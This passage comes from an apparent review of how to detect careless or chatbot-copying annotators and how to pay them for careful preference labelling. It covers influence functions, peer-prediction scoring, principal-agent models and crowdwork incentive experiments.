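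Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, made influence functions practical for reward models by compressing the numbers that describe each label's effect from 42 million to about 65,000. For 100,000 labels, the compression took 11 hours and the remaining calculation took a minute and a half.

They tested the method on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. In one version, they reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another they reversed 4.2% to favour answers that flattered or agreed with the user. The trusted sets contained good answers without the bias in question. The method rated a randomly chosen altered label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Most of the other scoring methods they tried reached about 60%.

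An 80% success rate in such comparisons still produces many false alarms when few labels are bad. If the suspicion scores of altered and unaltered labels followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that caught half of the labels altered for length would also flag about 12% of the unaltered ones. Roughly three quarters of the flagged labels would then be unaltered.

Min and colleagues then looked for mistakes in the original labels. People who checked the 100 most suspicious labels judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties. Among 100 random labels, they judged 13 wrong. The method is useful for choosing which labels to recheck, but a company that penalised annotators for every flagged label would often be unfair.

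Unlike Dawid–Skene, this method can expose a shortcut that most of the pool shares, because it compares labels with the trusted set instead of the majority. Min and colleagues detected bias with a trusted set of only 50 pairs, but the set has to resemble the training data. When they took the trusted pairs from HelpSteer2 instead, the figure for length fell from 80% to 62%. The trusted set also has to reflect the right values. If the experts who chose the trusted answers don't share the tastes of a careful minority, that minority's labels will look harmful.

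Influence scores might also help annotators improve. Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, who labelled a small set, and a novice, Bob, who labelled a large one. Both judged answers by correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted these qualities differently. Adjusting Bob's weights according to the influence scores raised his agreement with Alice by 15.8%. Bob was a formula that applied every adjustment, so the experiment gives little evidence of how people would respond to such advice. It also tested a difference in judgment rather than effort, and a bored annotator may already know what Alice would choose.

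### Annotators who copy a chatbot

Annotators who secretly use the same chatbot are hard to catch by measuring agreement, because they agree with each other. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look for agreement that a chatbot can't explain. The company asks a chatbot to label the pairs too, and groups them by its answer. Within each group, it calculates

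score = agreement on the same pair − agreement on different pairs

Suppose the chatbot chose A on every pair in a group, while careful annotators all choose A on the same 80% of pairs and B on the rest. Two careful annotators always match on the same pair, but their labels on two different pairs match only 68% of the time. The score is the difference between these rates, 0.32. Someone who copies the chatbot always chooses A, which matches a careful annotator 80% of the time whether or not the pairs are the same, so the score is zero. Two copiers also score zero because their labels always match, even on different pairs. Anyone who labels by flipping a coin scores zero too.

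Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref by replacing some of the annotators with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common answer. The new score ranked a real annotator above a cheat 85% of the time on average, compared with 68% for Dawid–Skene. In the worst tenth of trials, the figure was 77% or less for the new score and 41% or less for Dawid–Skene, which therefore tended to rank the cheats above the real annotators.

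The company had an advantage in this test because it used the same chatbot as the copiers. When a company doesn't know which chatbot the copiers use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with several chatbots and keeping the lowest. Older methods such as Dawid–Skene work well when copiers are rare or use many different chatbots, because the copiers then don't form a large group that agrees.

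Some real annotators scored below the average cheat. They may have been careless or had harder pairs. An annotator who thinks about each pair and then blends in the chatbot's opinion could also escape detection, because the method's guarantees for that kind of cheating require conditions that did not hold in the tests.

The score doesn't solve the problem of annotators choosing by length either. If two people always choose the longer answer, their choices will match more often on the same pair of answers than on different pairs, unless the chatbot also chooses entirely by length, so they could score as well as careful readers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk if chatbots become much better than people at a task, because people's remaining agreement might then consist mostly of shared mistakes.

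### Repairing data and restoring effort

Once the company discovers that Cal clicks at random, it can ignore those clicks, but it still lacks the judgments Cal should have made. On the two pairs where Ana and Ben disagree, the company has paid for three labels and still has no answer. If Cal had read those pairs as carefully as Ana and Ben did, the company would have an answer with about 89% confidence.

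Liu and colleagues distinguish solutions applied after annotation from those that give annotators a reason to do better work. A reliability score can serve either purpose. In the shouting experiments, people worked harder because they believed a microphone would pick out their individual voices. A score that a researcher calculates after the contract has ended, and never mentions to Cal, cannot have that effect. To change Cal's behaviour, the company would have to announce the score in advance and make pay, feedback or future work depend on it.

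Annotators also have a reason to raise their score without reading more once the score has consequences for them. If it measures agreement, they may choose what they expect others to choose, and those with unusual tastes may hide their preferences. Any scheme that bases pay on comparisons with peers has this problem.

A company can improve its labels without changing anyone's effort by using the scores to decide whom to rehire. Hata, Krishna and colleagues found that workers' quality stayed stable for months, which suggests that a low score, if based on enough labels, would also predict careless work on the next project.

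## Economic models of paying for unseen effort

Since the 1970s, economists have studied how to pay for effort that a buyer can't see, and a few have recently applied the theory to preference labels. Most of their models assume that people care only about money and effort. The models are therefore better for identifying which pay schemes make guessing worthwhile than for predicting how many annotators would guess.

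### Sharing the value of a joint product

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) studies groups whose members can see only their joint output. In the simplest case, the value of the output is the sum of everyone's efforts, and an effort of *a* costs the person who makes it *a*²/2. The marginal value of effort is then 1 and its marginal cost is *a*, so the efficient effort is 1.

Now suppose that n members share the product equally. Member i's payoff is

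(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)/n − aᵢ²/2

This member receives only 1/n of what extra effort adds but bears its full marginal cost, aᵢ, and so stops at aᵢ = 1/n. In a group of a thousand, each partner makes a thousandth of the efficient effort. The group's total output is n × 1/n = 1, the same as one person would produce alone, however many people join.

No way of dividing the whole product solves the problem, even with unequal shares. Border (2004) explains why in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of teaching notes on Holmström's proof. Suppose one member slacks a little and the product loses $1 of its value. Nobody knows who slacked, so each member's pay must fall by enough to deter that member from slacking. At the efficient level of effort, that is about $1 each, or $n in total for a team of n. But a group that always shares out exactly what it makes can cut total pay by only $1.

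The solution is an outside owner who can keep the money if the team falls short. Suppose ten people working efficiently produce 10, and the effort costs each of them 0.5. The owner promises each person 0.6 if the total reaches 10 and nothing otherwise. Anyone who slacks then loses 0.6 to save at most 0.5. The scheme can still fail if members expect each other to slack, because once two do, the others have no reason to work. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that the remedy does not generally work for people who dislike risk.

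Annotators fit this model only in part. Companies pay them by the task or the hour, and annotators hold no share in the finished AI model. On flat pay, an annotator who cared only about money and ease would make no effort in a pool of any size, so adding people could not reduce that effort further. The prediction that larger pools make people more careless comes from psychology, and this part of economics neither supports nor contradicts it for people on flat pay.

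The model is more useful as a warning about profit-sharing. If a company promised 1,000 annotators equal shares in the value of better labels, each would receive a tenth of a cent for every dollar of value that their own care added. Group targets have a similar weakness. In the groups of 500 that auditors assessed in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, one member who stopped trying would lower the group's expected approval rate by at most 0.2 percentage points.

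In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives the general rule that pay should depend on an extra measurement only if it adds information about what the person did. Once a company knows how an annotator did on gold questions, the finished model's performance adds almost no information about that annotator. Colleagues' results can be informative, because if everyone misses the same gold question, the question was probably hard. But Holmström warns that comparing people who work together can discourage cooperation or lead them to collude.

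### What a failed check has to cost

Suppose that judging a pair with care takes two minutes longer than guessing, and that the annotator's time is worth $15 an hour. Care then costs $0.50 a pair. If 5% of the items are gold questions and a guesser fails half of them, guessing stops being worthwhile when

0.05 × 0.5 × penalty > $0.50

The penalty for each failure must therefore exceed $20. If careful annotators fail 10% of the gold questions too, guessing adds only 40 percentage points to the failure rate, and the penalty must exceed

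$0.50 / (0.05 × 0.4) = $25

At that level, careful annotators lose 12.5 cents an item on average through slips and unusual tastes. The company would have to raise their pay by that much to keep them.

The calculation assumes that saved time is worth $15 an hour. On a piece rate with unlimited work, an annotator could use that time to guess at more pairs. If a guess takes five seconds and a careful judgment takes two minutes and five seconds, guessing earns more per hour unless the penalty is at least 38 times the pay for a label, even if careful annotators never fail. That minimum penalty is again $20 at 52 cents a label, and it rises to $38 at $1 a label. A company that raised its piece rate to get better work but left the penalty unchanged would make guessing more attractive.

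In theory, the company could save money by using very few gold questions and very large penalties. If 1% of items were gold questions, a penalty above $100 would be enough in the first example. Holmström describes a similar result by the economist James Mirrlees, in which making standards more lenient and punishments harsher can bring the outcome arbitrarily close to the results of perfect observation. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. Few people would accept a 50-cent task on which an honest mistake could cost them $100.

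Dismissal is a more realistic penalty. If an annotator's next best job pays $3 an hour less, dismissal costs them more than $25 when more than about eight hours of work remain. The threat is therefore weak on the last day of a contract. Dismissing people for a single failure would also be unfair, since a careful annotator who fails 10% of gold questions has an 88% chance of failing at least one out of twenty.

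Skimming is much harder to deter than guessing. Someone who skims at an effort of 0.6 would fail only about 0.4% of very easy gold questions. If skimming saves one minute per pair, the penalty would have to be about $1,300 to deter it.

### A pass mark or a sliding scale

A company can avoid punishing single mistakes by basing pay on an annotator's results over many checks. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare two ways of doing this, a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark and pay that rises linearly with the score. They assume that annotators are risk-averse and so prefer a guaranteed $500 to an even chance of $400 or $600.

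If the company could see the effort rate η, it could pay a fixed sum for the agreed level of care. Because it sees only a sample of checks, luck affects the annotator's pay, and the company has to pay more on average to make up for that. Liu and colleagues measure how much worse off the company is than it would be if it could observe effort perfectly. With n checks, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to

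- 1/√(n log n) for a pass-or-fail bonus
- 1/n for pay that is linear in the score

They also prove that no contract can improve on the 1/n rate, where n is the number of checks. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its former size with a bonus, and to 25% with linear pay. These rates describe what happens as n grows, so they don't show which scheme is better with only 20 checks.

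The 1/n is easiest to see in a simpler model from Holmström's lecture. Suppose a unit of effort e is worth $1 to the company and total effort costs the annotator e²/2. The company pays α dollars per unit of measured effort. If one check has an error variance of σ², the average of n checks has a variance of σ²/n. With r standing for how much the annotator dislikes risk, the best rate of pay is

α = 1 / (1 + rσ²/n)

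and the share of the possible gain that the two of them lose is rσ²/(n + rσ²). If rσ² is 10, they lose half of the gain with 10 checks, a tenth with 90 and a hundredth with 990.

A pass mark does worse because of how a sensible annotator responds to it. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, and reading another 10% of them takes time worth $50. The company repeats 100 pairs and pays a $600 bonus if at least 86 of the labels match. Fully careful annotators match on 95% of repeats (δ = 0.1).

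| Pairs judged with care | Chance of the bonus | Net gain from the last 10 points of care |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | – |
| 80% | 57% | $202 |
| 90% | 95% | $177 |
| 100% | nearly 100% | −$20 |

Extra care is very valuable near the pass mark but almost worthless well above it. An annotator who starts out reading everything can therefore save time at little risk, and does best by dropping to between 92% and 93%. If the company repeats 400 pairs and keeps the same standard, luck matters less, so the annotator does best closer to the mark, at about 88%.

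Liu and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The gain from extra care forms a bell-shaped curve around the pass mark that narrows as the number of checks, n, grows. The annotator settles on the falling side of that curve, where the gain from more care equals the burden of providing it. This point's distance above the mark shrinks like √(log n / n). The company can allow for this by setting the mark below the effort it wants. But an annotator just above the mark will sometimes miss it through bad luck, and will want higher pay for that risk.

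Under linear pay, reading fewer pairs always lowers an annotator's expected pay. In the same example, the company could pay $11.11 for each percentage point of matches above 50, the score expected from coin-flipping. Reading another 10% of the pairs then adds $50 to expected pay wherever the annotator starts. That just covers the time, so a slightly higher rate would make it worthwhile to read everything. With 100 repeats, luck typically moves the pay of someone at 93% by about $30, compared with $84 for someone working towards the bonus. With 400 repeats, the figures are about $15 and $58.

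A better check also reduces the shortfall. Liu and colleagues express the information in one check as

c² / (1 − c²η²)

where c is the strength of the link between effort and the result of the check. For the repeated pairs above, c is 0.9, while for an expert audit of unclear pairs it might be 0.3. At an effort of 0.9, linear pay based on the audit would need about 24 times as many checks. At δ = 0.52, the value implied by people's strong preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, it would need only about three times as many.

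### When annotators can't fine-tune their effort

In *Monitoring with Rich Data*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about bonuses. In their model, the worker chooses from a limited number of actions, such as reading every pair or reading half of them. A bonus with a suitable pass mark then does as well as any contract, in the sense that the shortfall shrinks exponentially with the number of checks. Under linear pay, the shortfall shrinks much more slowly.

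With the 100 repeated pairs and the pass mark of 86, an annotator who reads everything almost always passes and gets the bonus, while one who reads half has about a 0.1% chance. This assumes that those are the only two choices, so nobody can read 93% of the pairs and stay just above the mark.

The speed of the exponential improvement depends on which form of slacking is hardest to detect. Frick and colleagues also found that the pass mark should be as lenient as possible without making slacking worthwhile. With many checks, slackers rarely pass, and most of the remaining waste comes from hard workers who fail by bad luck. Many employers already seem to be lenient. In a survey that Frick and colleagues cite, the most common answer from firms with bonus schemes was that 75% to 100% of workers got the bonus.

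Liu and colleagues show how the two results fit together. If annotators can change their effort only in steps of size r, the exponential improvement depends on r² × n, where n is the number of checks. Halving the step size means the company needs about four times as many checks to tell neighbouring levels of effort apart. With very fine steps, it would need more checks than it could afford.

Continuous effort seems the more natural assumption, since annotators can read a little less of each answer or skip one pair in twenty. But many annotators don't know enough to adjust their effort so precisely. Few of the data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity were sure what standard they had to meet. The workers studied by Hata, Krishna and colleagues also didn't reduce their effort when a lower standard would have let them do less. A bonus may therefore work better in practice than the continuous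 model suggests, at least until workers tell each other what the standard is.

Telling people their running score could make a bonus less effective. Holmström gives the example of a salesperson who has already reached this month's target, or can no longer reach it, and delays further sales until next month. An annotator with 86 matches from the first 90 repeats has already earned the bonus and can guess for the rest of the week. Under linear pay, each match earns the same amount regardless of the running score.

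The ranking of the two schemes also depends on risk aversion. Liu and colleagues note in their paper on gold questions that a single check would be enough if annotators cared only about their average pay. In the example above, the company could repeat one pair and pay a bonus of about $1,111 only if the answers matched, adjusting base pay to keep average pay the same. An annotator who needs a predictable income to cover rent would probably turn this down.

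### When pay rewards speed

The company can count labels exactly, but it sees care only through occasional checks. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, set out to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. Holmström's lecture gives the argument for a seller whose sales are easy to count but whose effect on the firm's reputation isn't. For an annotator, the pay formula would be

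pay = base + α₁ × speed + α₂ × measured care

Time an annotator spends starting another pair is time taken from reading the current one. Raising α₁ therefore discourages care, because the annotator gives up more pay for each careful minute. The company can encourage care by raising α₂, or by lowering α₁ so that there is less to gain from hurrying. If working fast did not get in the way of working carefully, the company could set the two rates separately and pay the full value of each extra label.

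In the extreme case, the annotator divides a fixed amount of attention between speed and care. A minute spent on each must then earn the same, or all the effort will go to whichever earns more. Since the measure of care is unreliable, a high α₂ would make the annotator's pay depend heavily on luck, so both rates have to be low. If the company can't measure care at all, both rates should be zero, which means paying nothing extra for speed even though the company can measure it perfectly.

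An annotator might be able to guess in five seconds or judge carefully in two minutes and five seconds. If the annotator is paid a piece rate and nobody checks the work, guessing multiplies hourly earnings by 25. An hourly wage removes that gain, but the annotator could then sit idle. Time limits discourage idling, but a worker who gets five minutes' pay for a task, however long it takes, is effectively on a piece rate.

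Flat pay makes sense only if people do some careful work without a reward for it. Holmström's version of the model assumes they will, because some initial effort is pleasant, or at least better than doing nothing. This may be true of someone who likes comparing poems. But removing the reward for speed would probably have slowed down the contractor who told Cox about choosing answers at random, without making the choices any less random.

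A reward for measured care creates a different problem if people can raise the measure without taking care. Suppose the company wants e₁, careful reading, but its measure is e₁ + e₂, where e₂ is effort spent on beating the test, for example by learning to spot gold questions or keeping notes on earlier answers. If each kind of effort costs half its square, an annotator who receives α per unit of the measure sets both e₁ and e₂ to α. The total gain is

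α − α²/2 − α²/2 = α − α²

which is largest when α is ½. The company should therefore pay only half the full value of good work, and even then it loses half of what honest work would have been worth.

Holmström's real-world example is Wells Fargo, an American bank that pushed branch managers to sell more products to existing customers. As the bank tightened its daily targets, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. A rater needs much less nerve to pass a consistency check by always choosing the longer answer than a manager needs to open a fake account.

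Firms also rely on rules and job design, which can reduce the extra effort that careful work takes over careless work. Kittur, Chi and Suh did something like this when they made people count an article's references before rating it. Suppose a comprehension question makes annotators spend 90 seconds reading each pair. An honest judgment then takes only 30 more seconds, worth 12.5 cents, so the penalty needed to deter them from guessing at that point falls from $20 to $5.

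### Paying annotators to agree

Peer prediction compares annotators with each other to try to avoid the need for experts, gold questions and repeated pairs. Paying for agreement alone would not work, because annotators could agree perfectly by always clicking on the left. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solved this by subtracting two people's agreement on unrelated items from their agreement on a shared item. Zhang and colleagues' score for detecting annotators who copy from chatbots uses the same subtraction.

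Suppose that on every pair, 75% of careful annotators prefer the same answer (p = 0.75), and that this answer is on the left half the time. Two careful annotators agree about a shared pair with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Their choices on two unrelated pairs are on the same side half the time, so each has an expected score of 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125. Two people who always click left score 1 − 1 = 0, and two who flip coins have an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

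When annotators put in less effort, the expected score is

0.125 × η₁ × η₂

where η₁ and η₂ are the effort rates of the two people. If care costs 50 cents a pair and everyone else is careful, the company must pay at least $4 per unit of score to make it worthwhile. An annotator whose partner reads only half the pairs then gets an average of 25 cents for 50 cents' worth of care. If nobody else reads, care earns nothing at all. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that full effort and honest answers are stable under their scheme, meaning that nobody gains by changing alone, and that this outcome pays annotators the most. Universal guessing is stable too, so the company may have to persuade annotators that their colleagues are reading.

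Shared shortcuts cause a bigger problem. If everyone picks the longer answer, they always agree on the shared pair. On unrelated pairs they agree only half the time, if the longer answer is on the left as often as on the right. They each score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, four times as much as careful annotators, and save two minutes a pair. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that people who make no effort learn nothing about an item, and anyone can see which answer is longer without reading either.

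Picking the longer answer can score higher than careful reading even when only a minority of annotators use this shortcut. If length is unrelated to what careful annotators prefer, someone using the shortcut scores 0.5 with others who do the same and zero with careful annotators. The shortcut then scores higher on average once more than 20% of the pool uses it. If careful annotators choose the longer answer 60% of the time, the shortcut scores 0.1 even when everyone else is careful, compared with 0.125 for careful reading. In that case it scores higher once about 6% of the pool uses it, even without counting the time it saves.

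In 2016, Shnayder and colleagues extended this kind of scheme to tasks with more than two possible labels, such as a five-point scale. Their version rewards combinations of labels that occur together more often than chance would predict. Answering honestly earns at least as much as any other strategy, and strictly more than strategies that ignore the item. The proof assumes that the items are statistically alike and that annotators treat them all the same way. The company must also know which labels tend to go together, or have enough data to estimate this. But in the model, each annotator has just one impression of each item, which they either report or distort. An annotator who chooses by length replaces that impression with a different one, so the guarantee doesn't cover this strategy.

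In 2024, Chen, Feng and Yu designed a payment scheme specifically for comparisons. An annotator who prefers A to B earns a bonus if another person prefers A to some third answer, C, and pays a penalty if someone else prefers B to C. Each annotator needs to judge only one pair. The scheme assumes fairly strong consistency in preferences: if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C at least as often as either of those. It also assumes that annotators start with no idea which answer is better. Under these assumptions, honest reporting is stable and pays more than any other stable outcome in which everyone follows the same strategy.

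Choosing the longer answer also satisfies this kind of consistency, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. If careful annotators choose the better of any two answers 75% of the time and the three answers are in random order of quality, their expected payment is 0.083 units. If everyone chooses by length instead, the expected payment is 0.333 units, again four times as much.

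A company can remove the reward for a known shortcut by grouping the pairs according to that shortcut and scoring each group separately. Zhang and colleagues grouped pairs by a chatbot's answers. To remove the reward for choosing by length, the company can score pairs with the longer answer on the left separately from the rest. Annotators who choose by length then score zero, while careful annotators who choose the longer answer 60% of the time still score 0.105. Grouping doesn't protect against a cue the company hasn't thought of, such as a confident opening sentence.

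Peer prediction also underpays careful annotators with unusual tastes. Suppose an annotator belongs to a small minority whose preferences are the reverse of the majority's on 40% of pairs. With a careful partner from the majority, this annotator agrees on 52.5% of shared pairs and scores 0.025, a fifth of what the partner would score with someone of similar taste. At $4 a unit, the annotator earns 10 cents for careful work that costs them 50 cents. They could earn the full 50 cents by reading just as carefully and reporting what the majority would probably prefer, but the company would never learn of their disagreement with the majority.

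## Trials of pay, checks and purpose with workers

The economic models assume that people weigh money against effort. Researchers have tested how real workers behave by changing their pay, the checks on their work, or what they believe the work is for. Most workers in these trials corrected spelling, marked images or phoned donors rather than comparing chatbot answers. But many of those tasks had right answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy directly.

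### Higher pay and bonuses for quality

Raising everyone's pay may get more work done without making it better. In two experiments on Mechanical Turk that Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published in 2009, people who earned more did more tasks but didn't do them any better. They also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money didn't motivate them to take more care. Paying by quota instead of by the piece got better work for less money. Nesta, a British innovation charity, describes a trial in which higher pay sometimes made people less accurate at labelling information from disasters.

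Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that money can also improve quality. They added 20 typos to an article of 500 to 700 words and paid 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk 50 cents each to find the spelling errors. Some workers got no bonus, some got an extra dollar whatever they did, and some got the dollar only if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found.

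With either kind of bonus, workers found an average of 1.3 more typos. The conditional bonus was cheaper because only about half of the workers earned it. It cost 47 cents per worker, or about 36 cents per extra typo, while giving everyone the dollar cost 77 cents per extra typo.

The researchers also promised half of the workers that finding a single typo would earn them the 50 cents. Among workers with no bonus, those given this promise found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it. Buyers on Mechanical Turk can reject poor work, in which case the worker loses the payment and gets a worse record, so workers apparently treat even a flat rate as depending on quality. A model of annotators' effort that ignores their fear of rejection will predict too little effort.

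The fear of rejection may also explain why Mason and Watts found no gain in quality from higher pay. Ho and colleagues suggest that people who don't know how good their work has to be will try harder when more money is at stake, whereas people with an easy task or clear instructions already expect to be paid. If so, the vague standards that many respondents described to AWU-CWA and TechEquity might lead annotators who think they can meet them to take more care, but also keep those annotators worried about their pay.

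In a follow-up with 451 workers, bonuses of 50 cents and $1 produced better work, but a 5-cent bonus had little or no effect. On average, workers found 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar of bonus. In an earlier experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, students who got a very small bonus for correct answers to IQ questions even did worse than students who got none.

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, by Shaw, Horton and Chen, compared fourteen schemes on Mechanical Turk, including a warning that the researchers would review the answers, an appeal to do the right thing, and various payments for accuracy or agreement. According to Boing Boing's summary, *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the control group averaged 2.08 correct answers, and the two best schemes added almost half an answer. One penalised workers for disagreeing with others. The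 other described the Bayesian truth serum, a formula that rewards answers that prove more common than people predicted. The social and psychological appeals made no measurable difference. Small bonuses, only 3 cents on top of 30, may be one reason for the modest results.

### Where workers aim when there is a pass mark

In the economic model where workers can finely adjust their effort, they settle just above the pass mark. Ho and colleagues tested several pass marks for the $1 bonus with 585 proofreaders. Workers found 1.1 more typos when the mark was 25% of the typos that other workers found, and 1.2 more when it was 75%, though the gain at 25% could more easily have been chance. A mark of 100% brought no clear gain, perhaps because some people gave up.

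People with the lower mark could have done much less, which seems to contradict the model, but they couldn't aim for the mark precisely because they didn't know how many typos other workers would find. Another group knew that they needed five typos, which is 25% of the 20 in the article. They found 1.9 fewer than the group with the 25% mark, although they didn't stop reading any earlier. A company that wants effort well above its minimum may therefore do better with a relative standard than with a fixed number, but annotators would find it harder to know whether they had earned their pay.

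### Tasks where trying harder doesn't help

Ho and colleagues also offered a $1 bonus on three other tasks, each with base pay of 50 cents. In one, workers said whether the pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical. The researchers invited 800 people and offered a quarter of them the bonus for getting 80% of the pairs right. These workers were more accurate than any other group, including people who got $1.50 regardless of their results.

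The bonus had almost no effect on copying out handwriting. The 220 workers were already about 95% accurate without it, so they had little room to improve. On the harder of two passages, workers offered a bonus averaged 93.5% and those not offered one averaged 92.3%, a difference that could be chance. The bonus also didn't help when 400 people transcribed short recordings of strong accents. Accuracy without a bonus was only 75%, which left plenty of room to improve, but the bonus didn't raise it, whichever of three pass marks workers had to reach to earn it. The workers probably couldn't make out the missing words however hard they listened.

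Ho and colleagues suggest testing whether effort improves results on a task before offering a bonus. The company pays a small group a flat rate and checks whether people who take longer do better. In the proofreading task, each extra minute was associated with another 0.42 typos found, and in the picture task with another 0.17 correct answers. In the handwriting and recording tasks, time and quality were not clearly related.

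This test could mislead a company that buys preference labels. Annotators take longer over close pairs, where they are also most likely to disagree with an expert, so extra reading time might appear useless even if it helped. The company would do better to give everyone the same pairs and compare people's total times. It would also need right answers, perhaps from gold questions, and the questions would have to be hard enough for careful reading to make a difference.

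### Peer prediction with real players

Honest answers are one of several stable outcomes under peer prediction. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested which outcome people would reach. Nearly 2,000 workers on Mechanical Turk played a game in which children collect sweets from one of two equally likely houses. M&M's made up 20% of the sweets at one house and 70% at the other. Each player privately received either an M&M or a gummy bear and reported which it was to a clown. The clown couldn't check the reports and paid players according to how they compared. Most games lasted 20 rounds.

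In one version with three players, players would earn an average of 91 cents a round if everyone told the truth, and $1.50 if everyone claimed to have M&M's every time. The players couldn't talk to each other, but they could see earlier claims. By the end, all three players were always claiming M&M's in about 46% of games and had settled on the truth in only about 5%. When matching claims paid the same for either sweet, players in 36% of games settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common.

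For comparison, 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two thirds of them told the truth throughout, versus about 15% of those in the M&M's version. Paying people to agree seems to have made them think about what to claim instead of just reporting what they had.

The researchers then tried to remove the temptation. In a four-player version, identical claims earned only 15 cents each, while universal honesty earned an average of 50 cents. Players settled on identical claims in fewer than 2% of games, but only 16% of players were truthful throughout, and no group of four settled on the truth. If each player independently had a 16% chance of being truthful, all four would be truthful in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the drop from two thirds to 16% is a better measure of what went wrong than the absence of truthful groups.

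Some of this drop may not be due to the payment formula. The people on flat pay had no other players to watch or outguess, and the instructions had presented false claims as perfectly acceptable. The formulas were also older than Dasgupta and Ghosh's, which pays nothing to people who always give the same answer. But the four-player version suggests that making collusion unprofitable isn't enough to make people honest, especially if they find the formula confusing.

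A bigger difference is that players learned which sweet they had without any effort. An annotator has to read two answers before forming an honest opinion, so flat pay might work much less well than in the game. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks where answering honestly takes much more effort than answering strategically. Their experiment doesn't test that, because it measured whether players were honest and not how much care they took.

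There is some evidence that such formulas can make people more truthful. In a 2012 survey by John and colleagues, psychologists reported anonymously whether they had used questionable research practices. Those given incentives based on the Bayesian truth serum admitted to more of these practices than a control group did.

### Audits in call centres

Economists have also tested what happens when employees think fewer people are checking their work. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, varied the apparent audit rate at an American telemarketing company while employees did their normal jobs. The 768 employees in the trial phoned people to ask for donations to a non-profit organisation, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*.

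A significant share of the employees cheated more when they thought the company was checking less, roughly as the economic model predicts, but many others didn't change their behaviour. Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises trials of business policies, puts the difference between the two groups' responses at 78%, measured by the ratio of bad calls to good ones. A model that assumes every annotator will guess when guessing benefits them would therefore have been wrong about many of these employees.

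The employees who took advantage of weaker checks tended to be those who thought the company was unfair or uncaring. Bad treatment may have made them feel entitled to cheat, or those already cheating may have blamed the company to justify themselves. If bad treatment led to the cheating, better treatment could partly replace monitoring.

Pay can create cheating as well as reduce it. Flory, Leibbrandt and List, in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, compared wage contracts among more than 80 call-centre workers who made over 6,500 calls to donors. Paying workers based on their performance relative to colleagues made them more productive than a fixed wage did, but also led to considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers. Annotators competing for a bonus may have fewer ways to sabotage each other if they work alone, but they could still withhold advice on unclear instructions.

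Monitoring everyone also burdens people who would have worked properly anyway. A 2023 meta-analysis of electronic monitoring at work by Ravid and colleagues found no evidence that it improved performance, and found that it increased stress. Monitoring may still deter a minority of cheats, since an average can hide such an effect, and recording keystrokes is a poor way to check whether someone is thinking. But a company that adds such software to every annotator's computer can't assume that the labels will improve enough to justify the stress.

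Supervision can also hurt morale, since employees who didn't need it may resent it. A strict rule against turning off the software might have stopped the retail expert Dzieza interviewed from using chatbots, but it would also have penalised Chris for taking time to read the instructions.

### Having to explain a judgment

A company can also ask annotators to defend their choices. Weldon and Gargano found that people loafed less when they had to answer for their judgments. But more thought doesn't always improve a judgment. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked 160 students to make predictions, including the grades of a student called Robert. Some learned only that he studied for 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also learned irrelevant facts, such as that he was cheerful and played tennis a few times a month. Half of the students expected to discuss their impressions in a taped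 interview, and the rest believed nobody could trace their answers to them.

The average grade was 3.0, and the table gives the average distance between that figure and the students' predictions.

| | Study hours only | Study hours and irrelevant facts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untraceable answers | 0.58 | 0.32 | 45% |
| Expected an interview | 0.62 | 0.11 | 82% |

The irrelevant facts made everyone pay less attention to study hours, but they had nearly twice the effect on students who expected an interview. These students thought harder, as their written notes considered more sides of the question. One decided that Robert's cheerfulness meant he was superficial and so had poor grades. Extra thought was more useful when the extra facts were relevant. If Robert studied hard and also loved his courses, students who expected an interview made more confident-looking predictions, 0.78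 from the average compared with 0.67 for the others.

Each combination of conditions had only ten students, but a second task, predicting whether a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser, gave similar results. An annotator who expects to defend a choice might likewise find reasons to care about an answer's headings or number of bullet points. This would move their rating of the better answer towards the middle of the scale, much as careless rating does, even though they had worked harder.

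Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, tested the effect of explaining judgments on a task where people could learn the right answers. In their first experiment, 144 people estimated how poisonous imaginary bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. On 20 of the 250 practice rounds, one group had to explain their estimate well enough for somebody else to reproduce it, and they didn't know in advance which rounds these would be.

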